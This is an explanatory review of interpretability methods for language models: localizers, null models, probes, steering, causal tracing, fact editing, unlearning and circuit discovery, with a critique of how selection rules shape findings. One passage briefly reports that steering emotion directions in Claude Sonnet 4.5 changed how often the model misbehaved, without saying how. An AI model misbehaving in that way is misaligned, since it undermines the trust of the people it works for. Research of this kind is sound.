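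Strict thresholds can also hide real effects. Hupé argues that researchers should solve this by collecting more data rather than accepting more false positives. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend also showing results below the threshold, in fainter colours. In one of their examples, a strict threshold left a single active cluster on the right side of the brain, but the full map showed a weaker response on the left too. Researchers who study artificial neural networks could publish the *t*-values of all units for the same reason.

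Two sets of texts are never perfectly matched, so as researchers add more texts, the test will eventually detect a preference in almost every unit. With 240 texts per condition and a standard deviation of 0.5, a unit needs a preference of about 0.23 to reach a *t* of 5.1. With 24,000 texts, a preference of 0.023 is enough. Researchers should therefore report the size of a preference as well as whether it passed the threshold, and measure that size on separate texts.

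It is also unclear how many tests to count. Hupé notes that two researchers with the same data could reach different conclusions only because one planned more comparisons. Someone who tries eight localizers on 20 models and reports only the best result has searched millions of combinations of unit and localizer, so correcting for the 131,072 units in one model would be far too lenient.

### Shuffled labels and random weights

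To get a null model from *shuffled labels*, the researcher keeps the activations, randomly reassigns the labels "sentence" and "non-word" to the texts, and runs the localizer again. Repeating this many times shows how high the top 1% of units can score by chance. The method also accounts for correlations between units, because the activations stay the same.

However, shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the texts, including links the researcher didn't intend. If the sentences are longer than the strings of non-words, units that respond to length will easily beat the shuffled results. A network with random weights can help because it receives the same texts with the right labels. If its units show an equally strong preference, the texts and the network's design may explain the result without any learning. Song and colleagues, for example, found face-selective units in an untrained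 network.

Random networks preserve much of the structure in their inputs, which is the main objection to using them as a baseline. Many layers of the trained BERT contained plenty of information about parts of speech but did no better than the random copies. The researchers accept this objection and recommend reporting how much the trained network adds to what a random one provides. If the two perform equally well, the input could explain the result, but the trained network might still use the information.

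The language localizer compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of non-words. The two contain different tokens, so a random network might have units that reliably separate them. That would weaken the case that selectivity comes from learning language. But it wouldn't explain why a trained model makes grammatical errors when its selected units are disabled, since a random network has no grammatical ability to lose.

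A random network can also be too weak a baseline. Training creates many properties, such as outlier units, that have no special connection to the function under study, and an untrained copy may lack them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison a low bar and suggests alternatives, including partly trained networks and networks with only one block randomized. Another alternative is to rotate the activations, which mixes the units into new combinations without losing information. If the rotated units are as selective as the originals, there is little reason to think the individual units are special.

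Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, recommends null models that include what researchers already know. Rubinov estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks may have presented existing knowledge as a new discovery because they lacked such a comparison. For a language localizer, such a null model could predict each unit's response from text length and word frequency. The researcher would then test whether the unit still prefers sentences after accounting for those predictions.

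### Repeating the selection

If luck determined which units were selected, the selections from two different sets of texts should have only about 1% of their units in common. For the grammar localizers, the overlap was well above that.

High overlap doesn't show that the units have the function the researcher had in mind. A localizer might select the same units every time because they respond to text length. Units that are selected consistently needn't be important either, as the moral localizer's results showed.

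Low overlap between two selections can also be misleading. Suppose 20% of a model's units have the same modest preference for sentences. Chance will determine which of these units reach the top 1%, so two selections might share only about 5% of their units even though nearly all the units in both are selective. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem in brain imaging, where strict thresholds can make studies with similar results look very different. Comparing the *t*-values of all units would reveal agreement that the overlap doesn't show.

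Researchers can also repeat the whole experiment on other models to check that the result isn't specific to one network. Units in different networks don't correspond, so researchers have to compare the selected units' response profiles or the damage from disabling them. For small samples, Hupé suggests checking whether the effect always goes in the same direction, and recommends at least six subjects, because five would all agree by chance about 6% of the time.

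In all ten models in the first language experiment, disabling 1% of units did more harm when the units were language-selective than when they were chosen at random. If the models were independent, all ten would agree by chance only about 0.2% of the time. They aren't fully independent, so the true figure is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

An effect that appears in only some models is much weaker evidence than one that appears in all of them. If the selected units are compared with only three random sets, removing them will do the most damage in about one model out of four by chance, even if they are no more important than the rest.

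Replicating a result in other models can't reveal a flaw in the contrast if every model receives the same texts. For example, the arithmetic localizer might repeatedly select units that respond to long numbers rather than to arithmetic, and researchers would find this out only by comparing the hard problems with easy ones that have equally long numbers.

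## What follows when components are selected for other reasons?

Even a selection that repeats perfectly on new texts contains only the kind of component that the selection rule can detect. If a school picks its basketball team by height, measuring the players won't show that basketball makes people tall. Similarly, researchers who select units by one property partly determine what they will find when they study those units.

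A localizer selects components by their activity, but researchers also use many other selection rules. For each rule, the table lists the claim that the rule supports, provided the component still meets the rule on separate data, and a stronger claim that needs other evidence.

| Selection rule | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Active during a function | The function recruits the component | The function needs the component |
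| Easy to decode X from | The component carries information about X | The model uses that information |
| Tuned to a chosen shape | The model contains units with that shape | Other shapes are rare or absent |
| Large effect on the output | The output depends on the component | The component serves that output in particular |
| Matches brain data | Its activity varies with the brain's across these inputs | The model and the brain use it in the same way |
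| Has a readable label | Its strongest inputs have something in common | The label describes its effect on the output |
| Convenient to edit | A change there alters the behaviour | The behaviour normally depends on that place |

In the small arithmetic network from the first section, the rules can select very different units. Unit B responds to every sum, which makes it easy to decode from, but editing it is useless because it affects nothing. Unit A signals the end of every question, so it has a large effect on the output but carries no information about arithmetic.

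### Rising units and bell-shaped units

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested how much such choices affect well-known findings. They repeated four experiments inspired by neuroscience on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

One experiment looked for units that track numbers. A unit can do this in at least two ways. A *monotonic* unit becomes steadily more active, or steadily less, as the number grows. A *bell-shaped* unit is most active for one particular number and less active on either side of it, like some number neurons in brains.

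The researchers gave each model the text "The number is *n*" for every number from 1 to 40 and recorded the MLP units. They first ranked the units by linear correlation with the number. In every model, the best unit had a correlation between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers not used to choose it. All the top units were monotonic.

Linear correlation would give a bell-shaped unit a low score even if the unit tracked numbers perfectly. If the unit's activation formed an exact arch peaking at 18, the rise before 18 would partly cancel the fall after it, and the correlation would be only about −0.44. A noisy unit that rises unevenly, with a correlation of 0.7, would rank well above it.

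Wu and colleagues then ranked the units by how well a quadratic curve fitted them:

$$a(n) = b_0 + b_1 n + b_2 n^2$$

They took the 30 best units in each model. A unit counted as bell-shaped if the curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line did, and if the curve's turning point was between 5 and 36. They also checked whether bell-shaped units kept their response curves when the model read "seventeen" instead of "17".

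| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

Some models had no bell-shaped units in the top 30 of the linear ranking, but every model had hundreds or thousands further down. Someone using only that ranking could have wrongly concluded that language models represent numbers with monotonic units alone, and checking all 17 models the same way would not have revealed the error.

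The last column suggests that many of these units respond to the size of a number as well as to particular digits. The evidence is moderate, because randomly chosen units in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51.

Wu and colleagues call the quadratic ranking "shape-agnostic", but it can also miss some units. If a unit responded only to 17, the best quadratic curve would explain about 3% of its variation, and the unit would rank near the bottom. The experiment therefore shows that both shapes exist, but not how common each is.

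In one representative model, the researchers also looked for single units that respond to a concept such as Paris. The most selective units had a *d′* of about 6 in the data used to find them and about 2 in new data, a drop that *circular analysis* would conceal. For several concepts, the *d′* in new data was lower than the value made-up concepts produced. Forcing one of these units to a high value degraded the model's text and did not make the model write about the concept.

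### Two rankings for language units

Another of the four experiments tested for a double dissociation between Chinese and English. The researchers ranked units for each language, set the top units to zero, and measured the change in *loss*, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. They selected units using 32 of the 44 matched sentences in each language and tested them on the other 12.

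Their main ranking used *gradient-times-activation*:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \left| a \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \right|$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation and $L$ is the loss. The gradient, $\partial L / \partial a$, is the change in loss per unit of change in the activation. Since zeroing the unit changes its activation by $-a$, the product estimates how much the loss would change. The alternative ranking, *activation difference*, is the gap between a unit's typical peak activation in Chinese sentences and in English ones. Two invented units show how the rankings can disagree:

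| | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in Chinese | 5 | 1 |
| Activation in English | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in Chinese | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Activation difference | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation in Chinese | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The activation difference gives a higher score to P, which is very active in Chinese but hardly affects the prediction. Gradient-times-activation gives a higher score to Q, which is no more active in Chinese than in English but affects the prediction much more.

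Gradient-times-activation is an estimate because it assumes the loss changes at a constant rate as a unit's activation goes to zero. It can also give low scores to units that back each other up, like C and D in the arithmetic network.

Finding that ablation does harm adds a new kind of evidence when researchers selected the units by activity, but if they selected units by the estimated harm of ablating them, the ablation mostly checks that estimate.

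When gradient-times-activation was used to select the units, disabling the Chinese units hurt Chinese performance significantly more than English performance in all 17 models. Disabling the English units hurt English performance significantly more in only five models, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

Wu and colleagues also tested the interaction, which adds the two effects together, and found it significant in every model. They conclude that disabling a language's units always hurts that language more than the other, but a significant interaction doesn't establish this. In Llama-3.1-70B, disabling the Chinese units raised the loss by 8.8 more on Chinese than on English. Disabling the English units also seemed to hurt Chinese more, by 4.2, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The interaction is still positive, at 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6. It shows that the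 two sets of units do different things, but Chinese may be easier to disrupt in this model whichever set is disabled.

Wu and colleagues also ranked units by the activation difference in nine of the models. Chinese and English units then each passed the test in seven. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but on these counts the asymmetry disappeared. Either way, the claim that Chinese is easier to localize than English depends on how the units are ranked. The results still support the weaker claim that most of these models have some units that matter more for one language than for the other.

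### Decoding a map and matching a brain

Only one of the four findings held in every model without qualification. Wu and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from a model's activations. On cities left out of training, the probes explained 43% to 68% of the variation, but almost none when the researchers shuffled the locations.

They point out that this experiment didn't involve choosing single units or changing the model, so it avoided the choices that affected the other results. It supports only the claim in the second row of the first table. Some of the map could come from how a model represents the tokens in a city's name, since probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* could partly predict location from embeddings alone. The probes' success doesn't show that the model uses a map to answer questions.

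Selecting components because they match brain data raises a similar problem. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* started with about 32,000 sparse features of Gemma-2-2B. For each voxel, a regression picked the features (about 18 on average) that best predicted that voxel's response to 200 spoken sentences.

Two of the frequently selected features are active only on the first token of a sentence. The researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens, so longer sentences produced lower averages, which made the averages a measure of sentence length. Length may well affect the brain's response, but the match with that response doesn't explain why the model has features for the first token, since the model never computes the average.

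For the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, the features added nothing significant to *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected the words are. A feature can therefore match such a voxel just because the feature tends to be active when a sentence is hard to predict.

### Starting from content

Researchers who want to study a concept often begin with text about it. To build a direction for Paris, Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over a few sentences about the city, some of which described it without naming it. They then subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. After building the direction, they used *steering* to test whether it affected behaviour. They added it to the residual stream and measured how much more likely the model became to produce words like "Eiffel" rather than words about Tokyo.

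The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. When the researchers added a Paris direction to Llama-3.1-8B at 20% of the length of the residual stream, a story about a woman drinking coffee gained a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At 35%, the model only repeated "Parisian".

Steering strength can also create a false trend. With the same raw multiplier in every model, steering seemed to become more effective as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size. When the researchers set the strength as a share of the residual stream's length and chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts, steering still worked in every model, but the trend was no longer significant. A moderate upward trend remains possible, since the 95% interval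 for the slope runs from −0.11 to 0.73.

In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues applied a similar approach to emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which summarizes their work, they found directions for broad emotion concepts that carry over between very different contexts. Related emotions have similar directions, and the main differences among them correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. The model represents the emotions of both the current speaker and the other speaker. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those extracted from stories about other people.

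These findings about content support the claim that the model represents emotion concepts. Content alone could not show that the directions affect behaviour, but the researchers also steered the model along them, which changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved. The overlap with stories leaves the nature of this effect unclear. Adding a direction for fear might put the model into a state that works like fear, or it might make the model write as a frightened character would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore treats the work as evidence about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

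### Most of a concept's direction may have little effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how much of a content-based direction matters for behaviour. The researchers first used a different selection rule, calculating for each token in the vocabulary the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. They call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*.

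They then built a direction for each concept by recording Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another, using changes of equal size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. A researcher studying the whole direction would mostly be studying the remainder, which has little effect on the answer.

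Part of this result follows from the selection rule, because the researchers chose the J-space for its effect on words. A test of silent reasoning is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers ran 90 prompts of this kind, with directions built from other texts that implied the same unspoken concept. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 28%, but this fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its normal value. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by changing the J-space part in later layers.

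### From "represents" to "does"

The same researchers also show that a representation can affect one task and not another, even when it is equally present in both. They gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, and found the language's name in the J-space at similar rates in four tasks. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Effect of the swap |
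|---|---|
| Name the language | Changes from "Spanish" to "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | None, the model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | None, the model still notices a French sentence |

The model must have had some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it didn't depend on this representation of it. A researcher who found "Spanish" in the activations and saw fluent Spanish in the output might easily have assumed that the output depended on that representation.

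To show that a component does something, researchers have to change it and check for the effect they predicted, as Hu and colleagues recommend. When the J-space researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers for the capital, language and continent all changed to the correct ones for China. A direction that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce three correct answers. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures came from concepts that had been only weakly present before the swap.

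In Wu and colleagues' control for steering, a Paris direction had to favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo, a Tokyo direction had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither.

Even then, steering shows only that a component *can* change a behaviour. Testing whether the behaviour normally depends on that component requires an ablation. For the emotion directions, researchers would need to find cases where the model misbehaves without steering, remove the relevant direction, and check whether the misbehaviour becomes less common while unrelated behaviour stays the same.

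Anthropic reports that when its researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. Disabling language-selective units had nearly the opposite effect in the experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues, where grammar collapsed. Both groups selected components connected with language, but Anthropic selected them by their effect on words and AlKhamissi and colleagues by their response to sentences, and the two sets mattered for different abilities.

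### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Some researchers select components because they want to change the model, for example to correct a false belief or remove private information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a model stores a fact was almost useless for deciding where to edit it.

They localized facts with *causal tracing*, which works as follows:

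1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers.
4. See how much of the lost probability returns. The layers that restore the most appear to carry the fact.

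They then edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They edited each fact at several different layers and measured how far the probability of the new, false answer rose towards 100%. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact.

At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the fact seemed to be stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all the edits, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

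One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer but the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

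Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. A strong enough update at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at that layer, although many researchers had used edits to confirm their localizations. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where the model carries information, but not where to intervene.

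### Later studies of editing and unlearning

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports a result that favours localization. Its method selects individual neurons for each fact and edits them. When the researchers edited randomly selected neurons instead, edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to related questions. Selecting more neurons could improve the edit but made damage to unrelated facts more likely.

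This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings. They asked whether edits work better where a fact is more strongly localized, which a comparison with random neurons doesn't test. A selected set of neurons can easily work better than a random set even if edits elsewhere would work just as well.

Localization also has to stay accurate as training changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 800 weight matrices that mattered for a task and trained only those. They tested this on Mistral-7B with five tasks, including arithmetic and recognizing sentiment, and compared it with training all the weights and with training 800 randomly chosen matrices.

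Training only the selected matrices worked better than training everything, but no better than training randomly chosen ones, so the benefit apparently came from changing fewer weights. Chen and colleagues also found that the important components shifted during training, especially in the attention layers. Selecting components from a model that had already finished training did help, which supports their explanation that the shift had undermined the earlier selection. But this isn't practical, because researchers would have to train the model once to find out which parts to train.

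They argue that localization looks more useful than it is because researchers usually test it on factual knowledge, which depends more on MLPs and moves less. The table compares training selected and random components to make a model *unlearn* something, that is, to remove knowledge or a skill:

| What the model unlearns | Components | Success at forgetting | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
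| Hazardous biology | Selected | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Hazardous biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Selected | 95.5% | 36.7% |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |

The advantage is larger for biology, as Chen and colleagues predicted, but it is only about two percentage points.

All these studies evaluate localization without knowing where the model stores the information. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with about 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, and limited the training on each person's details to changing a chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods and checked which weights the methods changed.

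Each method's score is the probability that a weight that stored the information shows more sign of the unlearning than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best existing method, scored 0.515, while a simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO stopped the model from producing the addresses nearly as well as the simple method did.

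The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the information by training the models briefly on other people's details and then asking about each forgotten person 200 times. The two methods that try to localize information before changing it leaked many addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the method with the true location leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the method with the true location.

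Hase and colleagues showed that one can change what a model says without finding where it stores the information, but removing the information permanently may depend on finding it. That would also explain why an edit can pass an ordinary test but fail when someone tries to undo it.

The experiment's artificial setup limits this conclusion. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the chosen weights at random, so a method that looks for an important layer or module could not have found them. They acknowledge that ordinary training may not store a memory in any particular place. Their results show that knowing a memory's location helps when it has one.

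### When other selection rules are legitimate

None of these selection rules is a mistake in itself. Someone correcting a fact in a model can reasonably choose the layer where edits work best, provided they test whether the new answer holds when the question is reworded and whether similar facts stay unchanged. Someone reading information from a model can use a probe without showing that the model uses the same information. Wu and colleagues object to conclusions that depend on an unreported choice of units, layer or ranking. They accept that their models represent numbers and places and that steering works, and they don't claim that the resemblances between models and brains are false.

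Other selection rules can also find components that a localizer would miss. Ranking units by their effect on the output, for example, would find unit A immediately. Selecting components by the concept they represent is useful when nobody knows which task that concept matters for, as with the emotion directions.

Problems arise when researchers select components by one rule and describe them by another. For example, researchers who rank units by linear correlation with number can accurately report which 30 units have the highest correlation. To support the claim that language models represent numbers with monotonic units, they would also need to check whether the units left out of the top 30 respond to number in other patterns.

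## Does each function have one place in a network?

Looking for the part of a network that performs a function assumes that there is one such part and it is small. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that each ability of a language model comes from a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism. They argue that researchers rarely state this assumption but often build it into their methods, for example by giving the best score to the smallest set of components that preserves a behaviour.

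### Three ways for the assumption to fail

Suppose a network has three units and completes sentences with "is", "are", "was" or "were". It has to get both the number (singular or plural) and the tense (present or past) right. The assumption would hold if unit 1 tracked only number and unit 2 only tense. Here are three networks in which it fails:

- One unit serves both functions. Unit 1 is at 3 for plural past, 1 for plural present, −1 for singular past and −3 for singular present, and later layers work out both properties from that value. Units 2 and 3 do nothing.
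- One function is spread over all the units. Each unit independently guesses the number and is right 80% of the time. The network follows the majority and breaks ties at random.
- Two mechanisms are each sufficient. Unit 1 signals every plural subject. Unit 2 signals regular plurals such as "keys", and unit 3 signals irregular ones such as "mice". The network writes a plural verb if any unit signals.

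If half the sentences are plural and half are in the past tense, disabling units has these effects:

| Disabled | Shared unit: number correct | Shared unit: tense correct | Spread function: number correct | Two mechanisms: number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Units 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| All three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

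In the network with the shared unit, number and tense have the same location. In the spread network, every unit contributes to number, and there is no reason to pick one over the others as its location. In the last network, a search for the smallest sufficient set would return unit 1 and miss units 2 and 3, which together are sufficient without it.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers look for whole mechanisms by drawing a transformer as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,500 edges when researchers count each head's inputs separately. A circuit keeps only a small part of this graph active.

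Hanna and colleagues judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is the share of the gap between the full model's scores on the corrupted and original inputs that the circuit recovers. During the test, edges in the circuit carry their values from the original input, and all other edges carry their values from the corrupted one.

Testing every edge separately would take one run of the model per edge, so Hanna and colleagues estimate each edge's effect. Their method resembles gradient-times-activation, but it replaces the activation with the difference between the edge's activations on the two inputs. They average the gradient over several points between those inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. They then add edges in order of the size of their estimated effect, whether helpful or harmful, until the circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.85. Reaching 1 would require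 adding many edges that each have very little effect.

### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues used circuits to test whether language models have a counterpart to the brain's language network. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five tasks test *formal* competence, which is getting the form of language right, such as making verbs agree or giving the plural of a made-up noun ("one trult", "two trults"). The other five test *functional* competence, which is using language to do something, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box.

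If models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits should share many edges with one another and few with the functional ones. The researchers measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also measured how faithfully one task's circuit performs another task. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
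|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Two circuits of 1,000 edges each share about 200 edges at an overlap of 0.11 and about 260 at 0.15. Almost all the overlaps are larger than expected by chance, since the average circuit for a task contains only 0.7% to 3% of a model's edges. But the formal circuits overlap only slightly more with one another than with the other circuits, so there is no sign of a single set of edges that handles the form of language.

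Some closely related tasks overlap more. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlap by 0.43. Three tasks that involve following a situation, such as tracking objects in boxes, overlap by 0.27 on average.

Grammar in the tasks' English wording doesn't explain why the functional circuits overlap with the formal ones. The researchers added arithmetic in symbols and a task of repeating random tokens, and the circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal circuits by about 0.09.

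Many of the edges the circuits share are connections between MLPs. Every circuit included every MLP in the model, which makes these layers a large-scale version of the shared unit. Removing the edges common to all tasks shrank the circuits by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ablated whole heads and MLPs that recurred across examples of a task in five models. This did more harm than ablating random sets of the same size, but it harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the original one. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific to a task, but the neurons differed between examples of that task. The size of the components a researcher selects therefore partly determines whether the selection is repeatable across examples or specific to the task.

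### How can circuits share abilities but few edges?

Unlike the overlaps, the last column of the table shows that circuits do better on tasks of their own kind. Grouping tasks by which circuits can perform them puts the five formal tasks together. The separation became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or from single neurons.

Both results can be true because overlap counts every edge equally. For example, three circuits for agreement, made-up plurals and capital cities might each have 100 edges. If the agreement circuit shares 20 edges with each of the others, both overlaps are 20 shared edges out of 180 distinct ones, or 0.11. The agreement circuit can partly do the made-up plurals task if the 20 edges shared with that circuit include the path that carries "plural" from the noun to the output. But if the 20 edges it shares with the capitals circuit are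 general connections between MLPs, it may fail at the capitals task because it lacks the path from the country's name.

Hanna and colleagues therefore regard faithfulness on other tasks as a valid measure of similarity, but a circuit may score well on another task partly because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. The effect is also small. A faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the model's behaviour on another formal task, so the evidence favours a loose similarity among formal tasks over a common module.

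Another reason for caution about the low overlaps is that each comparison uses one circuit per task, and a task may have several.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their main task is to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something away. After "Mary and John met at the park, and John handed a ball to", for instance, the model should favour "Mary" over "John". They required a circuit to work when every other edge delivers zero, which is stricter than filling the rest of the model with activations from a corrupted input. (They call such a circuit a *sheaf*.) The search works as follows:

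1. Give each edge an adjustable number that determines whether it stays on.
2. Leave the model's weights alone and train these numbers towards three goals: the kept edges should give the right answers, there should be few of them, and the model should fail when only the other edges are on.
3. Save the resulting circuit, then search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

The first two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each was 100% accurate. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, including several kinds of grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

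Even without the penalty, two searches for the same task from different random starting points returned circuits that overlapped by only 18% to 26%. That is not much more than the 11% to 15% that Hanna and colleagues found between *different* tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and search methods differ, but it suggests that the circuits found for two tasks could overlap little even if the model handled both tasks in the same way.

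Chen and colleagues found that other search methods were also unstable. One method tests the attention heads in a layer one after another, and returned different circuits when the order of testing changed. Another returned different circuits when only the names in the sentences changed, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob.

How unstable a method is depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. With one method, circuits that only had to favour the right name over the wrong one overlapped by as little as 6%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Matching all the probabilities seems to rule out some of the many circuits that meet the narrower requirement.

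Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why there are so many circuits. Suppose a model has 20 edges, each of which adds between −1 and 1 to an answer's score. Keeping 10 of them gives 184,756 possible circuits. If only differences of at least 0.01 matter, there are about 2,000 distinguishable totals, so an average of 92 circuits produce each total. With enough edges, some circuits with the same total will have few edges in common.

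The argument gets weaker as the test includes more prompts. With two prompts, the example has about 4 million possible pairs of totals, which is more than the number of circuits, so coincidences are no longer guaranteed. The argument also shows only that some circuits agree with each other. Chen and colleagues have to assume separately that those circuits agree with the full model.

### Is there a common core?

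Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. They take this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But 20 random sets of edges as large as these circuits would almost certainly have no edge in common, and a circuit of only the 11 shared edges has an accuracy above 90%. Accuracy is still 86.7% with only three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and an attention head near the end of the model to the output.

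They then removed these three edges from the full model:

| Core edges removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues point out that no single edge is indispensable. Neither unit C nor unit D was indispensable in the arithmetic network either, though together they were vital. With two of the edges removed, the model does worse than it would by guessing between the two names, so the core clearly matters in the intact model.

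Their better evidence comes from splitting the task by the order of the two names. For each order separately, they found small, accurate circuits that avoid all three edges. When they excluded the core from the search for the combined task, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Researchers may therefore be treating two of the model's tasks as one, and the core may be what the two have in common.

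*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation. Using the method of Hanna and colleagues, it found separate circuits for different versions of the same task. A circuit found on one version also worked for the others in fewer than half of the comparisons.

### What remains of "the component responsible"?

Chen and colleagues' test doesn't establish their claim that all their circuits are active in normal operation, unlike the backup components that take over after an ablation. They run each circuit with about 96% of the edges set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use. A circuit that passes the test can do the task, but the intact model may do it differently.

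The two circuits are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%. In the toy network with two mechanisms, removing one left the other working perfectly. Both circuits may depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the leftover edges may interfere with the second circuit. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal made the rest of the model fail.

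Still, other experiments also provide evidence for multiple mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work on small networks trained on logical functions, where researchers could list every valid explanation and found several perfect circuits for the same behaviour. It also describes parallel pathways in Llama-2-7B that simultaneously write the same answer during step-by-step reasoning. Biologists use the term *degeneracy* when structurally different elements of a living system perform the same function.

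The alternatives may be more common for some inputs than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that appeared to produce answers in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

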